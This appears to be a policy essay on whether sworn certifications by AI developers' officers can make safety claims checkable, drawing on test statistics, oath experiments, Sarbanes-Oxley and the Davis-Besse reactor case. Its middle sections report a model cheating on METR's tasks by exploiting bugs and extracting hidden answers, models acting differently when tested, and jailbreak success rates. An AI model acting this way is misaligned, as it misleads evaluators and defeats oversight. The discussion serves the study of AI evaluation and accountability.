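A developer can truthfully swear to what it did and observed, such as which tests it ran on a model and how the model scored. It can rarely know that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because tests can miss a capability that the model has. An officer can swear that she believes a model is safe to release, but a prosecutor could prove that statement false only by showing that she did not believe it.

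The table lists six statements that Larch's chief technology officer might sign, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Sworn statement | What would show it false | Could a perjury charge rest on it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran our nerve-agent test on this model on 3 March." | No transcripts or computing records from that day | Yes |
| "The model scored 12 out of 100." | A log file showing 35 | Yes, if she knew the real score |
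| "We followed our written test protocol." | Transcripts that depart from the protocol | Yes, if the protocol is specific |
| "We have left out no result that points the other way." | A contrary result in the company's files | Yes, if someone finds it and can prove she knew |
| "The model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent." | A demonstration that it can | Rarely, because a demonstration shows only that she was wrong |
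| "The model is safe to release." | Perhaps nothing | Only if she privately thought it was unsafe |

### Tests, results and methods

Statements about a test's date, score and method describe events inside the company that leave records. When Larch puts its hundred questions to a model, it ends up with a hundred transcripts, a scoring file and a bill for computing time. An officer who invented the test would have to forge all these records or explain why they were missing. If she misstated the score, it would not match the scoring file.

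An investigator can check a statement about method only if the method was specified precisely. If Larch's protocol requires five attempts at each question with a web browser switched on, the investigator can count the attempts in the transcripts. Almost any amount of effort would satisfy a protocol that requires only "thorough elicitation".

Even an accurate score can leave out what the reader needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts, about 1.2%, drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them, but they can't calculate it from the card. An officer could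 have truthfully sworn to the figure of 4 in 328 without disclosing that rate.

### One set of runs, three results

A result can also depend on how testers choose to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

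GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three ways of treating the runs in which it caught the model cheating:

- Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
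- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art.

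If an OpenAI officer had sworn that METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, she would have told the truth and followed METR's standard method. But her readers would not have known that discarding the disputed runs gave a figure six times as high. A true but incomplete answer like this is generally not perjury. Readers therefore learn little from a sworn score unless the developer also states the scoring rule and how much the score depends on it.

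### Leaving nothing out

A sworn statement that the company has left out no contrary result is harder to check than a score, but it may be more useful because it turns selective reporting, which is usually lawful even under oath, into a potential crime. If Larch ran its test four times and got 12, 35, 33 and 38, its officer could truthfully swear to the 12 alone, but she could not also truthfully swear that she had left out no contrary result.

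The difficulty is deciding what counts as a result. Engineers routinely test a model informally during development, and one of them may have seen an alarming answer without writing it down. An officer cannot vouch for all of that informal testing, but she can vouch for every run of a named test on any checkpoint of the model since a given date, because an investigator could search the company's servers for those runs.

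Results from outside testers may be missing too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A statement that nothing has been left out should therefore also cover findings that the company stopped others from publishing.

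### How much a clean result shows

Larch's files are finite, so a search for a missing test eventually ends, but the inputs people might type into a model are practically unlimited. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains the difference in terms of logic. "The sandbox is never escaped" is a claim about every input and every number of steps. A single escape refutes it, but no finite list of passed tests covers every input.

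Passed tests can still put a limit on how often a model fails, provided they are a fair sample of what it will face. Suppose Larch puts *n* dangerous requests to its finished model, and the safeguards block all of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

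(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, Larch can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A popular model handles an enormous number of requests, so even a low failure rate can produce many failures. At a rate of 0.3%, a million dangerous requests like those in the test would produce 3,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but Larch cannot tell from this test. To bring the bound down to one failure per million requests, Larch would need about three million trials without a failure.

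The next table shows how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test without any failures. The percentages are Kaur's.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **1 in 1,000** | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| **1 in 10,000** | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| **1 in 100,000** | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A test with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public benchmark AdvBench, would therefore almost always catch a model that fails once in 100 requests, but would rarely catch one that fails once in 10,000. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. A result with no failures on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that a model fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1% by about 14, but it multiplies the odds that the model fails once in 2,000 requests rather than once in 1,000 by only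 1.3.

For very rare failures, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. A clean result from 100,000 trials shifts the odds by less than a factor of two if the failure rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that failures involving chemical or biological weapons are that rare, because nobody has good measurements of how often they happen.

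The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits, and I see no way to avoid its conclusion for a fixed list of prompts. But real test prompts are rarely independent. Developers often write them by varying a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation between them, a benchmark provides only about 29% of the information its size suggests.

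Skilled testers can learn more from each trial. Kaur imagines a team that would break through 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were acceptable. A single failed campaign by this team would be as informative as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the team sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. To know that the team would break through a dangerous model 90% of the time, the developer also has to test the team on a model that definitely has the capability. Kaur says almost no developers report the results of such a check.

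### Attackers who do not resemble the sample

A July 2026 comparison of four leading models by FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, shows both the value and the limits of a clean result. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested each model with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They then repeated the test with 500 jailbreaks assembled with expert guidance.

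| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 | 0 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| **Grok 4.5** | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |

This is good evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had much stronger safeguards than the other two. But by the rule of 3/*n*, if the 1,000 random jailbreaks were a fair sample, up to about 0.3% of the jailbreaks in the pool could be universal against Fable 5. The pool contained more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% of it would be more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks. If a million people each tried one combination at random, about 3,000 could succeed. An attacker needs only one, because a universal jailbreak can be reused and shared.

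The results for the two weaker models show why the bound cannot be applied to a different kind of attacker. If Google had relied on the random sample, its officer could have truthfully sworn that fewer than 2% of the jailbreaks tested on Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal. Of the jailbreaks built with expert guidance, 46% were universal. The two tests differed only in how the attacks were chosen.

The expert-guided jailbreaks are not the worst case either. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, even though they describe these as powerful. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The article estimates that an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the stronger models, if one exists. FAR.AI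 says the result is "not a certificate of safety". Having to spend that much might discourage a lone amateur, but it is little money for a government or a criminal gang.

Human testers who adapt as they go have done better against earlier models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies reports that AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, although the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

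Kaur describes this problem more generally. Without some assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in real use. The model might fail only on a kind of request that is rare in the test but common in real attacks. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

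An officer could therefore swear that none of 1,500 attempts produced a universal jailbreak, and describe how FAR.AI chose the attempts. If she swore that the safeguards stop 99.7% of attacks, she would be claiming to know what attackers will try.

### Why failing to find a capability doesn't show its absence

The same problem that affects jailbreak tests of safeguards is worse for statements about what a model can do without them, because testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out a capability. In AISI's hacking tests, for example, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the tests may have understated its ability. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) also quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that models now distinguish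 tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of behaviour can show that a model has a capability, but not that it has no hidden objectives or does not deceive people. Their reason is that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the conclusion.

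Their objection goes further than Kaur's. More trials would eventually detect a rare failure if the model behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere, but if it behaves differently in tests, even a million trials could miss the failure.

I think the argument is strong for hidden objectives but less clear for capabilities. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for "narrow capability bounds", yet they list "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that such tests cannot support. They don't say where the line between the two is. A small model that can't write a coherent paragraph about chemistry surely can't guide someone through making a nerve agent, and we can be confident of that without looking inside the model. The argument matters more for models close to a threshold, as the newest Claude models apparently are.

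Seth and Sankarapu also overstate what the law demands, at least in California. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Requiring an oath that the model lacks a dangerous property would create the demand that Seth and Sankarapu say nobody can meet.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol offers some evidence against their pessimism. OpenAI's monitoring and METR's tests caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring, because it suggested that they would also have caught something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better.

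Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without examining the model's internal workings. They also do not believe that techniques for examining those workings are mature enough yet to settle the matter.

A prosecutor would find it difficult to base a perjury charge on a claim that a model lacks a capability. If a university team later showed that Larch's model could help someone make a nerve agent, that would prove the officer wrong but not dishonest. To convict her, the prosecutor would need something like an internal report she had read that showed the model could help. A prosecutor who had that report could more simply charge her with lying about the company's test results.

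Under California's rule on unqualified statements, a prosecutor might argue that nobody could know what a model is unable to do. An honest belief would still be a defence, but a competent lawyer would probably add "to the best of my knowledge" or "in our judgement", which would make the statement about the officer's opinion rather than the model.

### What would refute "safe to release"?

Even if a model causes a disaster, the developer's statement that it was safe to release might not have been false. "Safe" normally means the risk is low enough to accept, and unlikely things sometimes happen. Whether the statement was true also depends on how much risk is acceptable in return for the model's benefits, which no test can settle.

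According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are effective, and biological misuse is only one part of the safety question. An officer who swears that her company's safeguards are "adequate" could therefore easily be wrong without lying.

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative claims that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. They argue that AI research has its standards backwards, because the most consequential claims are often the hardest for others to reproduce. A researcher who reports a routine result usually shares the code and data, but a developer that declares a model below a danger threshold may share only a summary.

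Two small audits support the complaint. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims from model documentation and evaluation reports, and judged 38.1% of them well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 12 developers and found that outsiders could directly verify 21% using only what the developers had released with them. Each audit used its own grading scheme, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Both also measured what the public can check. A prosecutor with a subpoena could check more, although Larch's files still wouldn't settle whether its model was safe.

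Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, require papers to list every safety claim, along with the exact version of the model, the test conditions and the remaining uncertainty. Authors with material too dangerous to publish would show it to a confidential panel. Those who couldn't do even that would have to "right-scale" the claim, or reduce it to what the available evidence supports. They could describe what they did, but not conclude that the model was below a threshold or fit for release.

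One objection is that a conference has no power over developers who publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that AI companies value the legitimacy of peer review and submit much of their most important work to NeurIPS. That may be true of research papers, but companies usually justify a release in system cards, which they publish on their own websites without a conference's approval. A legal duty would apply to system cards.

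If Larch published everything, anyone could rerun its hundred questions and get 12 again. This would confirm the score and the method, but it would not show that the hundred questions were the right ones. Right-scaling is more useful than reproducibility for an oath, because an officer who follows it swears to the score and leaves out the conclusion.

### Confidence without proof

People who work on safety cases would say that this standard is too high. Nobody can prove that an aircraft will never crash, but engineers still make structured arguments that the risk is acceptable, invite others to challenge those arguments, and say how confident they are. On this view, a developer that can't prove its model is safe can still show how strong its case for safety is.

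Seth and Sankarapu agree for modest claims with clear tests, but argue that aviation is different because engineers understand how aircraft fail and physics limits the conditions aircraft operate in. Frontier models have no comparable limits yet. A safety case for AI therefore deserves less confidence, but it can still be useful.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put numbers on that confidence. They took part of a safety case arguing that a model could not give serious help with cyberattacks, estimated how likely each piece of the argument was to hold, and combined the estimates. The fragment had only seven components, but to be 95% confident in the whole, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each one:

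0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

With only 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole would have fallen to about 70%. A complete safety case has many more components, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in judgements about uncertain future events.

Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and that all of them must hold. The result could improve if several different arguments supported the same conclusion, so that if one failed, the others could still hold. Barrett and colleagues also found the process useful, even though the numbers were uncertain, because it made them look for specific doubts and decide which to address first. They recommend including outsiders in the search because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

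A developer could also make a weaker claim with more confidence. For example, instead of swearing that the model poses no cyber risk, which is very hard to defend, a developer could swear that the chance of the model contributing to more than $1 billion of damage this year is below 2%. That claim might be easier to defend, and it gives a regulator more information.

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to a weather forecaster who says she is 95% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. After a few years, anyone can look up how often it rained on the days when she said that. Nobody can build a similar record for a developer's officer, because a developer releases only a few frontier models a year and the worst disasters may never happen. If the officer swears that she is 95% confident, a prosecutor can test that only against what she wrote and said at the time. But she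 could also swear to a list of the doubts the reviewers raised and which ones the company left unresolved when it released the model, and an investigator could compare that list with the reviewers' notes.

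## Do oaths and executive certifications make statements more truthful?

In experiments, oaths make people slightly more honest on average, and plain, specific wording seems to work at least as well as solemn wording. The evidence about executives is weaker. Since 2002, the heads of American public companies have had to certify their accounts. Findings are mixed on whether investors noticed, and convictions for false certification are rare. Congress also changed so many other rules at the same time that nobody can say how much effect certification had on its own.

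### Lying for small sums

*Truth Telling Under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of an oath in a laboratory in Montpellier. A sender saw the result of a die roll and reported it to a second player, who then guessed the number. A wrong guess changed the payments, sometimes in the sender's favour, so a sender could profit by misreporting the roll. The main experiment had 240 senders, who each made four decisions with different payments.

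Before entering the room, half the senders received a form on which they could swear on their honour to tell the truth throughout. They were free to refuse, but 115 of 120 signed. The researchers also varied the instructions. Some senders read only that they had to choose a message, while others read that they could tell the truth or lie.

When the instructions were neutral, 34.2% of messages were false without the oath and 30.4% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the instructions described false messages as lies, the oath cut them from 25.4% to 17.1%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Jacquemet and colleagues write in their abstract that falsehoods fell by fifty percent, but the oath alone cut them by only a third. Halving them, from 34.2% to 17.1%, took both the oath and the change in instructions.

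A second experiment, in which each sender made only one decision, gave somewhat stronger results. The oath reduced lying from 33.3% to 12.7% under the blunt instructions and from 43.9% to 27.3% under the neutral ones.

In the first experiment, senders who lied under the neutral instructions took longer if they had sworn an oath, typically 37 seconds rather than 31. Jacquemet and colleagues think these people knew they were lying but felt the game allowed it. An officer in an industry where everyone publishes their most flattering test result might feel the same about omitting a bad result.

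### Which words work?

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is the largest comparison of oaths. In the study, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned a little money by sorting numbers, reported their own earnings, and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. About 950 people took no oath. The rest were divided among 21 oaths, which they accepted by either ticking a box or retyping the text.

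People who took an oath reported 86.2% of their income on average, compared with 82.3% for people who took none. The difference of 3.9 percentage points, or 0.09 standard deviations, is very small by the usual conventions. The table shows the results for some of the oath wordings.

| Oath | Share of income reported | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| **Promises "honest information in this study"** | 85.0% | 27.5% |
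| **Promises honesty in reporting final income from the sorting task** | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| **Adds that misreporting is forbidden** | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| **Adds that dishonest reporting is fraudulent** | 88.2% | 22.2% |
| **Swears "upon my honor"** | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| **Appeals to the trust of fellow citizens** | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The most effective oath named exactly what people were about to report, and it worked even better when they had to retype it. Swearing on one's honour and appeals to trust, empathy or the signer's good character had no credible effect.

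These rankings are less certain than they look. Ten of the 21 oaths did better than no oath after the researchers corrected for making so many comparisons, but none of the more elaborate wordings did better than a plain promise to give honest information. The researchers who had helped choose the wordings also predicted which oaths would work, and their predictions had almost no correlation with the results.

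Co-author Sebastian Hafenbrädl suggests in IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) that oaths may be especially useful when employees report things that are hard to verify. This is encouraging for AI, where outsiders can verify little, but the experiment did not compare hard-to-verify reports with easily verified ones.

Other studies also find small effects. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 124 results that put the average effect of honesty oaths and pledges at 0.27 standard deviations, and possibly only 0.14 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports an effect of 0.13 across several studies, though the oath made people less honest in one of them. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports that dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%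 among future managers, but the evidence for the overall fall is weak (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test).

An oath also affects some people more than others. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2020), in *Who'll stop lying under oath?*, used similar tax games and found that an oath reduced the number of people who lied a little but not the number who lied habitually. Suppose Larch's model scores 22 on its nerve-agent questions, just above the danger threshold of 20. An oath might stop an officer from reporting the score as 19, but it would be less likely to stop one who had already decided to hide a score of 35.

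### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012, five researchers reported that people are more honest when they sign a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. They reasoned that signing first would remind people of their morals before they answered. The change was attractive because moving a signature box costs nothing, and governments in several countries tried it.

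The paper described two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 students, and a field study of 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who had a reason to understate how far they drove. It claimed that customers who signed first reported 10.25% more miles (Collins, *A default of disbelief*).

The effect of signing first disappeared in larger experiments. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies, with 5,794 people in total, that found no benefit. All five original authors helped run the sixth, which repeated their first experiment with 1,235 people. The original effect on how much people exaggerated their performance was very large, at about one standard deviation, compared with 0.04 standard deviations in the repeat.

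Kristal and colleagues also reexamined the insurance data. Before anyone signed, the customers who would sign at the bottom had about 75,000 miles on their cars, compared with about 60,000 for the others. Random assignment of so many customers should not produce a gap that large. In August 2021, the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the data. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September, according to a note by Mazar (2023), who co-wrote the paper.

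Kristal and colleagues compared two positions for a signature and did not set out to test whether signing is better than not signing, so their result doesn't contradict the experiments on oaths. It does show that a legislature should rely little on a form's clever design to make statements more truthful.

### From a 24p tax bill to a frontier model

The stakes in all these experiments were small. In the experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues, participants together evaded £738, or 14.2% of the tax due, and the average person owed about 24p. In Kristal's studies, nobody could gain more than $50. By contrast, the chief technology officer of a frontier developer might delay a product worth billions by reporting a bad result.

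The oaths in the tax game and the die game also carried no threat of prosecution, so these experiments measured only the effect of conscience. They show that an oath can do some good even when detection is unlikely. But they cannot show whether conscience still has much effect when a career depends on the answer, or what the risk of prison adds.

The participants also knew the truth, because they had seen the die or counted their own earnings. They signed once, alone, within minutes of the task. An officer usually signs what others have drafted, may sign again every quarter until it becomes routine, and has lawyers to suggest wording she is more comfortable signing. She may also sincerely believe something false because her staff never showed her the bad results, and we can learn little about that kind of error from an experiment on lying.

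### Certifying company accounts

The closest precedent came after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. On 27 June 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to their recent financial reports. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) explains that officers could instead attest that they were unable to certify the reports. The deadline for most companies was 14 August.

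The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 30 July, made certification permanent and extended it to all public companies. Neither of its two certification clauses uses an oath. Section 906 instead makes false certification itself a crime, with a maximum sentence four times that for federal perjury.

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the two officers certify** | They have reviewed the report; it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission; the accounts fairly present the company's finances; they are responsible for internal controls and have evaluated them; they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by people who run the controls | The report complies with the securities law's reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances |
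| **Knowledge** | Statements about the report's accuracy are "based on the officer's knowledge" | A crime only if the officer knew the report did not meet these requirements |
| **Penalty** | Mainly civil: the SEC can seek fines and ban the officer from running public companies | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison; up to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification was willful |

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act closes two gaps in perjury law. First, the certifying officer vouches that the report omits no fact whose absence would make it misleading, so true but incomplete statements are not enough. Second, although she certifies only what she knows, she is responsible for controls meant to bring problems to her attention. If she says nobody told her about a problem, she has to explain why those controls failed.

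### Did investors notice?

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies that faced the August 2002 certification deadline. Share prices neither rose for companies that certified nor fell for those that didn't, which suggests that certification gave investors no useful news. According to Hirtle, an earlier version of the study also found no unusual change in trading volume or in how much prices moved. Only a handful of companies failed to certify, and investors already knew that most of these were in trouble.

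Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, quotes Haslem's conclusion: "It imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit." But a flat share price is weak evidence that certification did nothing. If investors expected nearly every company to sign, they learned nothing new from the signatures, even if the threat of having to sign had made accountants more careful.

Other researchers did find that share prices reacted to the same order. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports that shares of certifying companies rose on average by more than would be expected from the market's movements. Hirtle found a gain of 0.3% to 0.6% for 42 bank holding companies on the day they certified, mostly among those that signed before the deadline. The gain tended to be larger for banks whose businesses were harder for outsiders to understand.

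Hirtle's result is relevant to AI because frontier developers are also opaque. If certification is most useful when outsiders can see little of a company's workings, a developer's oath might be more useful than an ordinary company's. But the Federal Reserve already reviewed these banks' reports and spot-checked the figures, so investors who trusted a bank's signature were partly trusting the examiners. Frontier developers have no equivalent examiners yet.

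### Did the accounts become more honest?

The effect of certification on the accounts themselves is harder to measure. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) examined companies that certified voluntarily and found them less likely to inflate their earnings. But companies that already reported honestly had less to fear from certifying, so certification may not have caused the difference.

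In 2008, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies made less use of accounting judgements to make their earnings look better. But they did more real earnings management, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These methods can be just as misleading about a company's health, but the books remain accurate, so an officer can honestly certify them. An AI developer could respond to an oath in the same way. An officer who would never falsify a score might approve a test in which staff make less effort to bring out the model's abilities.

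Even the fall in accounting manipulation can't be credited to certification. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors, barred them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, and required management to report on internal controls, with an auditor's opinion for larger companies. Finance chiefs had also just watched Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapse. Almost all public companies came under the new rules at about the same time, so researchers had no good comparison group.

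For AI, this means Sarbanes-Oxley is better evidence for a package of certification, audits and controls than for a signature alone.

### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

There seems to be no reliable public count of convictions under section 906, but they are rare, partly because prosecutors have little need for the section. It requires proof that the executive knew the accounts were false, and prosecutors who can prove that can usually also prove securities fraud, which carries up to 25 years in prison.

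The first major test of executive certification was HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive, signed a sworn statement under the SEC's order in August 2002. The fraud did not become public until March 2003, and for those seven months investors had no way to tell his false statement from hundreds of true ones.

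Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five former finance chiefs testified that he had known about the fraud, and one had secretly recorded him for the FBI. Scrushy's lawyers replied that his subordinates had run the fraud and hidden it from him, and that the witnesses, who had pleaded guilty, were hoping for lighter sentences. On 28 June 2005, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

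Bernard Ebbers, the head of WorldCom, had used much the same defence in New York three months earlier. A jury convicted him of fraud and false filings under older laws, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. The two cases differed in what each jury believed the defendant knew, and the new certification law did not settle that question in Alabama.

Four years later, in a civil suit by shareholders, an Alabama judge found that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. A civil claim need only be shown to be more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. Civil liability may also be a more realistic threat to an AI developer's officers than criminal prosecution.

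The certification still had some effect inside HealthSouth. According to the SEC's civil complaint, senior officers went to Scrushy in mid-2002 because they were worried about having to certify the accounts, and he agreed not to insist on inflated earnings in future. Weston Smith, then the finance chief, signed anyway. But the following March he went to the authorities, which did more to expose the fraud than Scrushy's own certification, and he pleaded guilty to charges that included a false certification.

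### Signatures further down the company

A chief executive can't personally check the accounts of a company with thousands of employees, so many companies ask subordinates to certify their own parts first, a practice called sub-certification. Each quarter, a plant's controller might sign for its sales figures and a division head for the division's results, and so on up the hierarchy until the two top officers sign. The Act does not require sub-certification, but it gives those officers a strong reason to want it.

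At Larch, the engineer who ran the nerve-agent test would attest to the score, the head of safeguards to the filter version, and the security chief to the incident logs. The chief technology officer would sign last. If the model scored 35 and the draft report listed 12, the engineer would have to lie in writing, refuse to sign, or get the figure corrected.

Sub-certification could well matter more than the threat of prison, because it raises the odds of discovery. Each additional signer is another person who knows the facts and has been asked about them directly. A refusal also leaves a record. If an engineer declines to sign in a memo to the chief technology officer, who then signs anyway, a prosecutor has evidence of the officer's knowledge, which was so hard to establish in Scrushy's case. The experiments also offer some support, because the engineer promises something narrow and specific,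 the kind of oath that was most effective in the tax game.

The evidence that sub-certification works comes mostly from people who run such systems rather than from controlled studies. Sub-certification can protect the executive at the top, who can say she relied on her staff. Junior employees may sign whatever they are given because they could lose their jobs for refusing. Sub-certification also fails if the people signing are part of the fraud. At HealthSouth, the accounting staff made the false entries themselves and could have certified them to one another every quarter.

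## What has certification achieved in other safety-critical industries?

Signed certifications have helped authorities punish false statements about reactors, cars and computer security, but they have rarely exposed a lie or prevented harm on their own. In the cases of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, Volkswagen and Boeing, the false statements were discovered because someone measured the product independently or because the product failed. Well-known scandals are a biased sample, since nobody counts the cases in which officers decided not to lie, but they do show how useful a signature was once regulators had doubts.

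### Sworn letters about a corroding reactor

The Atomic Energy Act requires companies to make reactor licence applications and related statements under oath or affirmation (GovInfo). The applicant or an authorised officer must sign, under the current federal rule (eCFR). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, expects only a modest benefit from the oath. Its main purpose, according to an NRC notice, is to make signers more aware of their legal duty to tell the truth. Another section of the Act gives the NRC a stronger threat, the power to revoke a licence over a material false statement (GovInfo).

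The system failed in 2001 at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. A federal appeals court described the events in an opinion that the NRC (2010) later attached to a filing. The plant's cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes the carbon steel of the reactor's lid if it leaks. Sixty-nine nozzles passed through the lid, and a similar plant in South Carolina had found cracks around some of its nozzles. A cracked nozzle could blow out and let the coolant escape. In August, the NRC told high-risk plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting longer. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in April 2002.

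The NRC sensibly asked the company to describe every inspection in the past four years, including anything that had stopped inspectors from seeing the bare metal. The company had to answer under oath, and NRC rules also required the answer to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Perjury law alone would have allowed a true but misleading answer like Samuel Bronston's.

Rodney Cook, a contractor, coordinated the reply. Cook (2001) circulated a draft, in *Serial 2731 8-23-01 Prasoon's comments and resolution*, with a space for a vice president to affirm that it was true "to the best of my knowledge, information and belief". The draft still contained an engineer's objection that its description of the 1998 inspection was "not a correct statement". It also claimed that inspectors had seen about 90% of the nozzles in 2000. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of the 2000 inspection,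 had first written 95%. His colleague Prasoon Goyal doubted both figures because boric acid had blocked much of the view.

In October, the company sent the NRC a count of nozzles for each inspection. At trial, a government expert compared its claims with the plant's own videos.

| Inspection | Nozzles the company claimed to have seen, out of 69 | Nozzles visible on video | Nozzles visible well enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
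|---|---|---|---|
| **1996** | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| **1998** | 50 | 43 | 18 |
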